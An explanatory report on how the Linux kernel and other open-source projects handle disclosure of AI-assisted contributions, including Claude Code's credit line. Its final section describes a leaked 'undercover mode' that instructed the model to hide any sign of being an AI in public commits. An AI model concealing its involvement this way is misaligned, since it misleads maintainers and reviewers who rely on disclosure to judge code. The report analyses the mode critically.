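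A tag in this format shows that a contributor used AI, and which model, but not what the model did or how. Someone who had a model translate a patch description would add the same line as someone who had it write all the code. A companion page in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, asks contributors to be open about their use of tools in cover letters and patch descriptions, for instance by listing the tools. It explains that reviewers can use their scarce time better if they know which parts of a contribution came from people. The guidelines exempt spelling corrections and similar small changes, but cover descriptions that an AI wrote or translated. Contributors choose their own wording, so these disclosures are harder to search or count than tags.

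At first, contributors who followed the rule got an error message from checkpatch, the script kernel developers use to check their patches. The script required an email address after the tag, so it flagged "GitHub Copilot:claude-sonnet-4.6" as invalid. Levin wrote a fix in March.

The documents also differed on how binding the rule was. Under the policy, contributions "should" include the tag. In the spring, Corbet noticed that the kernel's main guide to submitting patches didn't mention it, and added a paragraph telling contributors that they "need to" acknowledge any advanced coding tool. The only penalty was that failing to do so might "impede the acceptance" of their work.

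### The dispute of July 2026

The dispute began after Jori Koolstra (2026), who had read the policy, named the model in some clean-up patches as the policy required. On 1 July the maintainer Christian Brauner asked the mailing list why the kernel needed to know which assistant a contributor had used. He complained that the kernel's history was turning into a free advertising platform for AI companies and their proprietary models. Brauner's patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) proposed replacing the whole first part of the tag with a fixed word, giving "Assisted-by: LLM". In the first version, he wrote that this would still warn reviewers who wanted to take special care over AI-generated work. But he added that he would personally prefer to end all disclosure requirements, and the next day he suggested letting each part of the kernel set its own requirements.

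On 2 July Jeff Layton of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, proposed removing the tag. Layton's reasons were that many people ignored the rule, that the tag advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained what the information was for.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, asked Layton not to do this. He agreed that the name was unimportant, and told contributors to make one up if they liked. He wanted "the 'signal'" that someone had used an LLM so that he could review the patch accordingly, and he said it was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. If he suspected somebody had left the tag out, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them". Stoakes, in an email quoted by Pinchart (2026), asked whether a rule was worthless just because some people broke it, since people break every kernel rule.

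Kroah-Hartman's answer addresses Layton's question about purpose, but it doesn't show that the kernel needed a tag. A maintainer in the same discussion used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, and only needed it to be readable when the patch arrived. Layton asked whether the cover letter would be enough. A single patch also has a space for comments that don't enter the commit history. Pinchart, who became the most persistent defender of requiring disclosure, also preferred to keep it out of the history.

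Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) saw no use for the tag even during review, arguing that careless AI patches are easy to recognize anyway. He said their descriptions read as if written by a former literature professor newly hired as a junior programmer, and their code is full of useless comments and needless rewriting. He suggested teaching Sashiko, an automated reviewer, to spot such patches and add a warning, which he thought would be more reliable than asking people to label them. He would also have required a human to write, or to review and modify, every patch. Automated detection might catch the worst submissions, but a carefully edited AI patch would show few of these signs.

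By 22 July Corbet was ready to apply Brauner's simpler tag, but he was nervous about setting policy by himself. He reposted Brauner's patch (2026) and asked for the views of the Technical Advisory Board, a committee of kernel developers that had originally produced the policy. Some maintainers replied that they approved, and by 7 September the tag specified on the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page was "Assisted-by: LLM", optionally followed by the names of analysis tools. This label is barely more specific than the one rejected as too vague in the draft of the previous November.

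### Developers with unreleased models

The strongest practical objection to naming models came from Theodore Tso, who has worked on the kernel since the early 1990s. In a message of 3 July, which Carvalho Chehab quotes, Tso pointed out that some developers might be using unreleased products whose names aren't public. If they followed the original rule, they would announce the product in a record that anyone can search and nobody can quietly edit afterwards. Otherwise they could leave out the tag and break the rule, or take up Kroah-Hartman's offer and invent a name. (Anthropic has an internal "undercover mode" for its staff's contributions to public projects.)

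Tso wrote only that this might be happening, and nobody in the discussion gave an example. But AI companies use models internally before release, and many companies that build products on Linux also contribute to it. So the situation he described is realistic, though nobody knows how many patches it affects.

By itself, the argument supports an exemption only for unreleased models, not for models that anyone can buy. Brauner's wording doesn't distinguish between the two, so "Assisted-by: LLM" could mean last year's commercial chatbot or a system that nobody outside one company has tested. A contributor could have written "LLM:unreleased" without revealing a product name, and reviewers might have found that useful, but nobody seems to have suggested it.

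Tso also thought the name of the harness was becoming more informative, since developers can run the same model in OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode. He listed three tags he would accept: "OpenCode:Gemini 3.5 Pro", which names the harness and the model; "Claude Code", which names only the harness; and plain "LLM". A developer using a secret model could still have named the harness, provided that the harness was public.

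### Tracing code to a model version

When Brauner asked why the kernel collected model versions, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons from the earlier discussions. If a court ruling put a particular model in a bad position over copyright, developers could find the patches it might have tainted. They could also find a model's patches if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether the information would ever prove useful for either purpose.

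The tags have a standard form in the commit history, so one command would list every patch tagged with, say, claude-sonnet-4.6. Developers could then check those patches for the flaw or rewrite them. The tag has to include the version because a later model from the same company may have different training data and behave differently. Changing the tag to "LLM" ended this use, because a search would return every labelled patch, whichever model had helped to write it.

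But the search would have missed most of the code it was meant to find. In July, Corbet counted 706 tagged patches in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3, LinuxStans reports that LWN counted 1,884 tagged patches out of a record 18,533 up to the seventh test release, or about 10%. LWN thought the real share of AI-assisted work was surely much higher. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed in October that around 90% of contributors now use LLMs. His guess can't be compared directly with the count of patches, because contributors may use AI for only some of their work. But if AI had helped with only half of the patches in 7.3, about one in five of the AI-assisted patches would have carried the tag.

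The labelled share doubled in about three months, and during that time the maintainers stopped asking for the model's name. Some contributors may have been more willing to use the simpler tag, or more contributors may have been using AI. The two counts also cover different parts of the development cycle, so they don't show whether compliance was improving.

Some contributors left the tag out because they had never read the rule. Others knew the rule but didn't disclose their use of LLMs, partly because they feared a backlash against people who use them. Few maintainers asked, so leaving the tag out carried little risk. Even when contributors included the tag, at least one maintainer was deleting it from patches before accepting them. Corbet mentioned this on 22 July and asked whether removing the brand names from the tags would be enough to stop the deletions.

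An incomplete list of patches would still have had some value. After a security discovery, developers could have started with the tagged patches, which might have shown whether one model's code contained more of a certain flaw. The list would have been less reassuring about copyright, since the kernel would still be exposed to claims over unlabelled patches. In both cases, developers have other ways to search. They can compare the kernel's code with the work a model is said to have copied, or look for a known type of flaw with a tool such as Coccinelle. Both methods would also find code from people who hadn't disclosed using a model.

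Corbet concluded that the kernel should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it. Enforcement would have been hard, since a maintainer usually can't prove that a contributor used AI, let alone which version. Collecting the information automatically would have been easier than relying on contributors to disclose it, because a coding assistant can generally read its own settings. Automatic collection would have helped with contributors who forgot the tag, but not with those who wanted to hide their use of AI.

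### Labels for tasks

The July proposals most useful to reviewers would have added a description of what the AI had done. One developer suggested a comment after the tag, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" and "generate some test cases" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Pinchart supported the idea. In his view, most people in the discussion had said that how a contributor used AI was the most important information, and nobody had shown interest in keeping the model's name.

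Hildenbrand turned this into a draft rule, which Stoakes (2026) quotes. If AI had generated significant portions of the code, comments or description, contributors would have had to add the tag and briefly describe how they used AI. Naming the model would have been optional. Hildenbrand also wondered why the tag let contributors list analysis tools, so Stoakes searched the kernel's whole history for tags that mentioned them and found 30.

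Ryabitsev, who had objected to tags in 2025, showed a shorter version that he was already using in b4, a program that helps kernel developers handle patches. One b4 commit carries the line "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which means that an AI helped design the change and write the code and tests. The line doesn't advertise anything or record the exact model. Ryabitsev said it was easy to get a coding assistant to add these labels itself by putting instructions in a file that it reads before starting work.

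| Tag | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse | The AI tool, the model version and two analysis tools |
| Assisted-by: Claude Code | The harness |
| Assisted-by: LLM | That the contributor used an LLM |
| Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases | One task, in the contributor's own words |
| Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests] | Several tasks, in short standard terms |

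Ryabitsev's terms are easier to search than free text, but they don't show how much of the code came from the AI or whether a person checked it. "Codegen" could mean one function or the entire patch. Hildenbrand's free-text comment could distinguish the two, as in his example "generate most of the code", but a contributor who wanted to play down the AI's part could write something vaguer.

Neither version became policy. Stoakes had hoped to add an optional description of tasks first and argue about a compulsory one later, and Ryabitsev didn't ask for his labels to go into the July patch. The maintainers agreed to remove the model's name, which almost everybody could accept, and postponed the addition that many of them preferred. By October they were discussing whether to have a tag at all.

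### Torvalds's position and the rule now

The Maintainers Summit met in Prague on 8 October 2026 and agreed to abandon the tag. LinuxStans, drawing on LWN's account of the meeting, reports that Brauner said the tag had become pointless, while Shuah Khan still found it useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, but Arnd Bergmann thought this would help him decide whom to spend time on. The next day Levin, who had written the original policy, posted a patch to remove the tag from it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported its removal.

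Pinchart was unhappy that nothing would replace it. He expected contributors to resist when maintainers asked them about AI, and argued that a written rule makes clear what the project wants even if some contributors ignore it or cheat. He wrote that the project has always had contributors like that and has always rejected their work.

Torvalds replied on 13 October that the kernel would not make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular jobs. He wrote sarcastically that if using tools cast doubt on a programmer's competence, Pinchart should give up compilers and write low-level assembler code by hand. Torvalds expects contributors to do their best and understand their own code. In July he had told another kernel mailing list that Linux was not an "anti-AI" project and that people who objected could leave, though he has also said that nobody has to use AI.

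The comparison with compilers is a good argument against banning AI, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure. Maintainers can allow any tool and still want to know which one a contributor used. At the summit, Torvalds made a better argument for dropping the tag. He said that many contributors were ashamed to admit using AI and that a compulsory label might scare them away from it. He also thought the real problem was patches from people who knew neither the kernel nor how to use the tools. He thought maintainers should give those patches low priority and the project should make it harder for newcomers to contribute. A tag doesn't help much with that, since it looks the same on an expert's patch as on a beginner's.

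Torvalds had just begun using AI on the kernel himself. In October he put a set of experimental patches in his public repository, in a branch whose name ends in "with-llm". He wrote in the description that Claude Code, under his direction, helped with the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text. He disclosed more than the tag ever required by naming the harness, listing the tasks and stating who was in charge.

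Levin's removal patch was still pending on 16 October. By 5 November the published Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution or mentioned Assisted-by. It still bans AI sign-offs and requires submitters to review the code and take responsibility for it. The separate guidelines on tool-generated content also remain in force, as Pinchart had pointed out in July when Layton first tried to remove the tag, and they still encourage contributors to say which tools they used. Summit participants suggested doing this in the cover letter. Reviewers will see the information when they need it if the contributor provides it, but anyone who later wants to trace a model's code will have to search years of email and match the messages to the patches.

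The policy still requires one kind of disclosure about AI-assisted work on bugs. An AI assistant that finds a bug must normally also write a fix and test it. If it can't build or test the fix, or can't reproduce the bug, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers lose too much time on unverified reports. It must then leave everything for a human to review, and may never send a patch or report itself.

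## Bans, required labels and voluntary labels in other open-source projects

The kernel developers' original demand for an exact model version was unusual. Other open-source projects that want a label usually accept the name of a tool or a general term for AI. Some projects ban AI-written code, and a few let contributors decide whether to mention AI. A project's policy depends largely on whether its developers worry more about copyright claims or about reviewers' time.

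### Bans

Gentoo is an operating system based on Linux. Its *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) forbids contributors to submit anything "created with the assistance of" AI language tools. Gentoo's council said it could revisit the ban if someone finds a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns.

NetBSD, another free operating system, bases its ban on ownership. It tells developers not to add "tainted" code, which the project may have no right to distribute, and presumes that all LLM-generated code is tainted. Developers can add such code with "prior written approval by core", the group that runs the project, according to the wording Seven Spirals quoted in *NetBSD Bans AI-Generated Code* on the news site Slashdot.

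Servo is a browser engine, the software that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. It bans "content generated by large language models" from code, documentation, comments and pull requests (changes that contributors propose through sites such as GitHub). The project gives four reasons. Contributors submit plausible code that they don't understand, which wastes reviewers' time. The code may have security flaws, and a browser has to cope with hostile websites. It may reproduce copyrighted work. Servo also objects to the energy and water that AI uses and to the working conditions of the people who help build it. A label could help with the first three problems but not the last. The Libre News' *Should FOSS allow AI contributions?* reports that Servo's steering committee rejected a proposal to allow code completion, even though contributors would have had to label the results.

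Gentoo's wording is broader than Servo's. It seems to rule out a fix that a person typed by hand after a chatbot explained the bug, whereas Servo lets people ask AI tools questions but warns that the answers are often wrong. But Gentoo's ban applies only to its own work. Gentoo still distributes programs whose developers used AI, so anyone running it with a recent kernel is running AI-assisted code.

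QEMU, which imitates one computer's hardware on another, based its ban on the DCO. In its *code provenance* policy, the project argues that contributors can't sign the certificate without understanding the copyright status of their code, and that nobody knows the status of a model's output. It therefore declined any contribution "if use of AI is either known or suspected". The kernel developers use the same certificate but came to the opposite conclusion.

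On 29 May 2026 a QEMU developer proposed relaxing the ban. Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, pointed out that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. The draft allowed AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, because QEMU could easily remove these if a copyright problem emerged. Contributors would need a maintainer's agreement to use AI for anything else.

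Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, saw a contradiction in this. A maintainer could reasonably waive limits meant to save reviewers' time, but the whole project should follow limits meant to contain a copyright problem. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code too specific to QEMU for the model to be likely to have copied it. That is plausible for code that connects two parts of QEMU, though the maintainer would still be guessing about what was in the model's training data. Maydell was least keen on allowing AI-written documentation, which doesn't have to compile and pass tests as code does. Documentation should also record what the programmers intended, and that is lost if a model writes it by describing the code.

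Bonzini also proposed a label much like the one Ryabitsev was using for kernel work. With a line such as "AI-used-for: code (refactoring)", contributors would tell reviewers what the AI had done without having to name the model or tool. They could include a prompt if it was specific enough to show how they had guided the model. One example of a prompt not worth including was "Write testcases for the new functions".

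GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable programs), combines a partial ban with a label. Under its *AI Policy*, GCC declines "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from LLM output. According to It's FOSS, this means about 15 lines, roughly the point at which copyright applies, and one person's smaller changes can together reach that limit. Maintainers may accept shorter changes, and test cases of any length, but the commit message must have an "Assisted-by" tag. Without the tag, maintainers couldn't count the small changes. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

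### Required labels

Fedora, another Linux distribution, lets contributors use AI. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) requires them to disclose it when "the significant part of the contribution is taken from a tool without changes". Disclosure is advisable for other uses and unnecessary for grammar and spelling. A contributor who rewrites a few lines of a model's code could argue that disclosure is no longer required.

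Fedora recommends an "Assisted-by" trailer and gives two examples, "ChatGPTv5" and "generic LLM chatbot". An employee of an AI lab could use the second label for an unreleased model and follow the rule without revealing anything about the model, which avoids the problem Tso raised for the kernel. But Fedora also wants the labels to help it evaluate the effects of AI tools, and "generic LLM chatbot" would not help it compare tools.

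LLVM, a collection of software for building compilers, requires contributors to label "substantial amounts of tool-generated content". The project says the labels are meant to help reviewers, "and not to track which parts of LLVM are generated". According to the LLVM source repository, the suggested label is a line in the commit message that names the code assistant, so a contributor could name the harness but not the model.

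LLVM is mainly concerned about "extractive" contributions, which take more of the reviewers' time than they are worth. Contributors must read everything the AI produced before asking anyone else to read it, and must be able to answer questions about it. They may not use AI on tasks marked "good first issue", which LLVM sets aside to help newcomers learn.

Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has a stricter rule. Under its *AI Usage Policy*, "All AI usage in any form must be disclosed", including the name of the tool and the extent of its help. After a run of bad submissions, the project announced that outsiders could use AI only on issues the maintainers had already accepted, and that anyone who submitted bad AI-generated work would be banned immediately. The maintainers, many of whom use AI every day, are exempt from the restriction to accepted issues.

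The programming language Rust has the most detailed policy of these projects. Five teams adopted it for the project's main code repository, but it isn't an official position of the whole project (Nelson, 2026, *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*). Rust's *LLM Usage Policy* bans documentation that an LLM wrote, even if a person has heavily edited it. Contributors can submit LLM-written code only if it is well tested and a reviewer has agreed in advance to look at it. Also, only members of the Rust organization can submit LLM-written code that affects critical parts of the compiler.

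These pull requests get an "ai-assisted" label that doesn't name the model. Rust also posts them to a private channel, where its members can discuss whether contributors are learning anything and coming back. The teams call this an experiment and plan to use the results in a later policy.

### Voluntary labels

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports hundreds of open-source projects, recommends adding a "Generated-by" line with the tool's name and version to the commit message. It hopes software could later collect these lines into a record of where the code came from. Its draft guide, *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, describes the line as a convention, not yet a requirement across the foundation. The guide's examples include "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", which is a model, and "Cursor", a code editor that can run many different models. Even if everyone added the line, the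 record would therefore be of limited use for tracing code to a particular model.

web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, which governs a shared collection of tests for web browsers, encourages authors to describe in the commit message how they used an LLM. It is stricter about conversation than about code. Contributors must label any LLM-written text in a discussion and keep it separate from their own.

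Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, held a vote on how to treat generative AI in contributions. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records eight proposals, which developers ranked along with "none of the above". At least 409 of the 1,045 developers voted. The winning text "neither endorses nor prohibits" generative AI, and encourages contributors to disclose their use of it without requiring them to. Contributors must still understand, review and test what they submit, and they are responsible for its quality and legality.

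Debian voters rejected a complete ban, which lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. It needed a three-to-one majority because it would have amended Debian's founding principles. A proposal that asked people to avoid LLMs and required them to disclose any use also lost, by 230 to 176. The winning proposal's result against a similarly permissive one, which said contributors "should disclose" substantial AI help, is probably the best test of opinion on disclosure. Voters preferred the winner by 203 to 148, but the two texts differed in other ways, so some of those 203 people may not have objected to disclosure.

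### The rules compared

| Project | Operative words | Must contributors name the model? | Where the label goes | Response to hidden AI use | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | "expressly forbidden" | Not applicable | Not applicable | No set penalty | Copyright, quality, ethics |
| NetBSD | "tainted code" | Not applicable | Not applicable | No set penalty | Copyright |
| Servo | "must not include" | Not applicable | Not applicable | No set penalty | Reviewers' time, security, copyright, ethics |
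| QEMU, as of May 2026 | "known or suspected" | Not applicable | Not applicable | Rejection, even on suspicion | Copyright |
| GCC | "decline any legally significant contributions" | Not specified | Commit message | No set penalty | Copyright |
| Rust | "Must disclose that an LLM was used" | No | Label on the pull request | Warning, then a possible ban | Quality, reviewers' expertise |
| Fedora | "MUST disclose" | No | Commit message, or wherever authorship appears | Fedora's council handles complaints | Learning how AI affects the project |
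| LLVM | "be transparent and label" | No, but the example names the tool | Pull request or commit message | Request for justification; moderators may lock the discussion | Reviewers' time |
| Ghostty | "must be disclosed" | No, only the tool | Not specified | Immediate ban if the work is bad | Reviewers' time, quality |
| Apache Software Foundation | "a recommended practice" | No | Commit message | None | Record of the code's origin |
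| Debian | "do not require them to do so" | No | Contributor's choice | None | Trust in contributors' judgment |

### One pull request under three rules

Suppose a newcomer asks a coding agent to fix a crash. The agent finds the cause, writes 40 lines of code and two tests, and drafts a description. The newcomer reads it all, runs the tests, and submits the change with a note about what the agent did.

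If a newcomer submitted a crash fix whose code, tests and description all came from a model, Servo would reject it however good it was. The newcomer could use what they had learned about the crash to write a new fix, but Servo's policy doesn't explain how different it would have to be. Rust explicitly lets people study an LLM's solutions and then write their own from scratch.

An LLVM reviewer could accept the change. The note would satisfy the labelling rule, although LLVM strongly recommends that people write their own descriptions. If the reviewer asked why the fix needed 40 lines, the newcomer would have to answer and not just pass the question to the agent. LLVM would refuse the AI-written fix if the crash was on its list of good first issues, or if the agent had submitted the change without a person's approval.

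Debian would judge the fix as it judges any other. The newcomer could delete the note without breaking a rule, but would still have to understand the code and be able to justify its legal status. (GCC could take the two tests and refuse the 40 lines.)

If the newcomer removed the note before submitting the change to Servo or LLVM, the reviewers would see the same code and might well accept it.

### How often contributors declare AI use

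About half of Ghostty's pull requests included an AI disclosure within weeks of its rule taking effect, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, an article based on a talk with Ghostty's founder. About 10% of the patches for Linux 7.3 had the kernel's tag. Ghostty is a much smaller project, and its contributors may use AI more or be more likely to know the rule.

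Neither figure shows how many people used AI without declaring it. To estimate that, researchers would need evidence other than the contributors' own labels, such as an anonymous survey or usage logs from the coding tools.

One of Rust's rules depends on a similar count. If more than half of the pull requests accepted in a six-week period are LLM-created, the teams will stop accepting new LLM-created ones for at least ten days. The rule is meant to keep AI from overwhelming the project or becoming a practical necessity for contributors. But the teams can count only the LLM-created pull requests they know about, so a pause would hold up contributors who label their work but not those who hide their AI use.

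### Why bans and labels both depend on honesty

Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that a maintainer can't tell from a proposed change whether a person or a model wrote it. Style is harder to detect in code than in prose because there are often only a few sensible ways to write it, and a one-line fix has no style to detect. Rust exempts "trivial" changes from most of its restrictions because anyone making them would write nearly the same thing.

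Longer contributions may contain more clues, but a contributor can edit them out. Some coding tools add a credit line to their work, but a contributor can delete it, and Anthropic's undercover mode leaves it out. People can also break the rules by accident. According to one of the losing proposals in Debian's vote, programmers may use an editor's autocomplete without realizing that it relies on generative AI.

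Reviewers who rely on these clues can also suspect the wrong person. Rust warns its reviewers that "Style is not evidence", and that people writing in a second language, neurodivergent people and those who explain too much are the most likely to be falsely accused. It tells reviewers not to investigate contributors themselves and, unless a breach is clear, to prefer reporting privately to the moderators over accusing someone in public. QEMU's ban allowed code to be rejected on suspicion alone. That would have caught more AI-written code than a rule requiring proof, but wrongly suspected contributors would have had no easy way to show that they wrote the code themselves.

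Supporters of these rules mostly accept that they can't catch everyone. Rust calls many of its clauses "unenforceable" and aims instead to "remove plausible deniability", since someone who has read a clear rule can't later claim to have misunderstood it. This is presumably why lying about AI use is the only offence for which Rust sets a formal penalty.

Berrangé made a legal version of this argument when proposing QEMU's ban in 2023. Reviewers have always had to trust what contributors tell them about the origin of their code, and a written rule shows that the project tried to make its expectations clear. If someone breaks the rule, that person is responsible, not the project. This may help QEMU in a dispute, but the project would still have to find and remove the copied code.

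A labelling rule is easier to follow than a ban. Someone with a good AI-written fix can add one line to its description, whereas under a ban they must abandon the fix, rewrite it or lie. That advantage shrinks if reviewers treat labelled work worse. Ghostty's maintainers will close an outsider's unsolicited pull request if the outsider admits using AI, but may review it if the outsider doesn't mention it.

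LLVM, GCC, Ghostty and Debian all require contributors to understand the code they submit. Reviewers can check this more easily than they can prove where the code came from, because they can ask the contributor why it works as it does. A contributor can get around the test by pasting the question into a chatbot and sending back the answer, but the test also catches people who copied code from somewhere else without understanding it.

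## Claude Code's credit line and Anthropic's internal undercover mode

Some coding tools label their own work, so programmers don't have to remember to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a credit line to the commits it makes for ordinary users. But its source code leaked in March 2026 and revealed a mode for Anthropic staff working on public projects. This mode removed the credit line and instructed the model not to mention AI.

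### What coding tools add by default

Claude Code ends a commit message with a trailer such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6", followed by an Anthropic email address. The trailer names whichever model the programmer is using. In November 2026 VelvetShark, a personal website, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 as current examples. Claude Code also adds the line "Generated with Claude Code" to pull requests. If someone runs it on the web or controls it remotely, it adds a link to the session as well.

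Users can reword or remove all of these. One example in Anthropic's settings guide replaces the model's name with the line "Generated with AI" and a co-author called "AI". A project can also keep a shared settings file with its code, and this file takes priority over contributors' usual preferences. Maintainers who want "Assisted-by: LLM" on every AI-assisted commit could presumably use the file to make Claude Code add it, though contributors could still override the setting on their own computers.

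OpenAI's Codex can add itself as a co-author without naming the model, but only for users who have turned on a feature, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. GitHub Copilot's cloud agent lists itself as a commit's author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. A trailer links to the full session logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

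Claude Code's line therefore identifies the model, Codex's shows only which tool the contributor used, and Copilot's can lead a reviewer to a record of the process. None of the lines describes the tasks the AI did. A commit made by Claude would have the same trailer whether Claude had corrected a spelling mistake or written a whole program.

Claude Code's trailer has a standard form, so researchers can easily search for it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) draws on 7,786,771 public commits with the trailer, made by 185,517 people over 13 months. Corbet had hoped the kernel's tag would create a similar searchable record, but that depended on contributors writing the tag themselves.

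The study's total of commits made with Claude's help is a minimum, because some users turn the credit line off and others let Claude write code but make the commits themselves. Its claim that researchers can detect every such commit is therefore too strong.

VelvetShark mentions that people may remove the line because they want to be the sole author of a personal project or have to follow an employer's rules. Users gave other reasons in a Hacker News discussion of the leak that begins with a comment by d4rkp4ttern. One saw the line as an advertisement presented as a disclosure, like "Sent from my iPhone". Another leaves Claude out when they found the bug themselves and checked Claude's fix. A third gave "hysterical" maintainers as the reason.

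### The leak

On 31 March 2026, Chaofan Shou discovered that Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Code's source code, and announced it on X. A routine update on npm, a public site where programmers download software, had included a debugging file that pointed to a complete copy of the code. *Inside Claude Code* dates the upload to 30 March and reports that the leak contained more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic removed the package, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times.

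The leak exposed the harness, not the Claude model. An Anthropic spokesperson called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

Anthropic had good reason to worry about codenames at the time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that, days before the source code leak, the company had left a draft blog post where anyone could read it. The draft described a powerful new model that Anthropic called both "Mythos" and "Capybara". The leaked source code also contained the name Capybara, as an example of what Claude was supposed to keep secret.

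Outsiders would probably not have found the undercover mode without the leak. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, and the build software removed the staff-only parts from the customer version.

### How undercover mode worked

Undercover mode was only for Anthropic employees. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes Claude Code hiding its part in public code but doesn't mention this restriction. Ordinary customers kept the default credit line unless they removed it.

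When an employee used Claude Code, it checked the repository (the project's store of code) against a list of internal ones. Undercover mode switched on unless the repository was on the list. The mode also stayed on if Claude Code couldn't identify the repository, because an employee might start in a temporary folder and then send the result to a public project. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, called this "a one-way door" because employees could force the mode on anywhere, even for internal work, but had no setting to force it off.

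The mode removed the standard credit lines and gave Claude instructions for writing commit messages and pull requests. Claude was also not given its own model name. The instructions' first paragraph ends with "Do not blow your cover", as quoted in The Register's *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026). They then list what Claude must leave out.

| What Claude had to leave out | Would including it reveal a secret? |
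|---|---|
| Internal codenames, such as Capybara and Tengu | Yes |
| Version numbers of unreleased models | Yes |
| Names of internal projects, tools and chat channels | Yes |
| Any hint of which model or version it was | Only if the model was unreleased |
| The phrase "Claude Code" | No, it is a public product |
| Any mention that it was an AI | No |
| Co-author lines and any other credit | Only if they named something secret |

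In a post quoted by Scientific American, Kim said it was reasonable to hide internal codenames but "a different thing" for the AI to "actively pretend to be human".

"Pretend" may be slightly too strong, since Claude didn't have to claim that a person wrote the code. The instructions asked it to write as a human developer would and to describe only what the change did, as most commit messages do. But a reader who saw such a message under a person's name, with no credit line, would assume that person wrote the code.

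### Whether codenames explain the missing credit

According to a comment in the leaked code, the mode is meant to prevent leaks of model codenames and other internal information. This fully explains the first three rows of the table. It also explains why Anthropic had to change the default credit line, which automatically includes the current model's name. Otherwise, an engineer testing an unreleased model would have published its name with every commit.

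The need to hide codenames doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the credit line without replacing it. "Co-Authored-By: Claude" would have revealed no codename, and "Generated with AI", the example in Anthropic's guide, would have revealed even less. Claude was also unlikely to add a secret model name to such a label by mistake, because it didn't have the name.

The instructions also prohibited crediting models that were already public. A Hacker News user called mzajc quoted their examples of forbidden messages, which include "1-shotted by claude-opus-4-6" (meaning the model succeeded on its first attempt) and a co-author line for Claude Opus 4.6. Nolan, writing on the day of the leak, described Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's most powerful current model. Commits by Anthropic's customers carried the same name by default.

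A reasonable argument for hiding the names of released models too is that if staff named only those, every unlabelled commit would be a clue that Anthropic was testing something new. Using the same label for every model would prevent this just as well as hiding every name.

Anthropic openly advertised its use of AI in general while its software removed the evidence from individual contributions. In a December 2025 post quoted by Willison, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that Claude had written every line of the 259 pull requests he had completed in the previous 30 days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code by hand’*, reported in June that Cherny was still working this way.

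Anthropic declined to comment to The Register and did not respond to Scientific American, so other explanations for the missing credit are guesses. The Register suggested that the mode might be a response to open-source projects that ban AI-written code. That would explain why a generic label wasn't acceptable, since those projects would reject code with any AI label. But the instructions don't mention bans, and the mode worked the same way on projects that welcome AI.

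*Inside Claude Code* suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to secretly test advanced models and work with unannounced partners. This explanation is closer to the stated purpose, and it would justify hiding a partner's name or an unusual model. It is a weaker reason to hide AI use altogether, because a line such as "Generated with AI" identifies neither the partner nor the model. A Hacker News user, petcat, thought Anthropic wanted to protect Claude from ridicule if its code was bad.

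A more mundane possibility is that an engineer who was asked to stop codenames from leaking removed every credit line because that was easier than deciding which ones were safe, and didn't think about the maintainers who would read the result. The detailed ban on mentioning AI makes this less convincing, since somebody had to write it, but a rule written in a hurry could easily be too broad.

### Ordinary confidentiality or deception

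Defenders of the mode on Hacker News made two main arguments. The first was that Anthropic had done nothing unusual, since companies don't want their internal names in public code and any customer can remove Claude's credit line by changing a setting. One user called the story a "nothingburger". The second argument was that a person still submits the code and answers for it, and a project's history should record who is responsible for a change. These defenders compared Claude to a text editor, which nobody lists as a co-author.

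Customers can choose to remove Claude Code's credit line and can restore it later, but in undercover mode Anthropic made that choice for its employees, who couldn't reverse it with a setting. Employees could still add a disclosure by hand or tell the maintainers in a comment, because the instructions applied only to what Claude wrote. They saw a notice explaining the mode the first time it switched on automatically, so they had some reason to know that the usual line was missing.

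The argument about responsibility is stronger, and the kernel's sign-off policy is based on the same idea. But the kernel at that time required a label as well as a responsible human. Knowing whom to blame for a bug doesn't help a reviewer decide where to look for it. One Hacker News user wanted AI-written code marked because it "makes different kinds of mistakes" from human code. Kroah-Hartman's reason for wanting the kernel's tag was similar.

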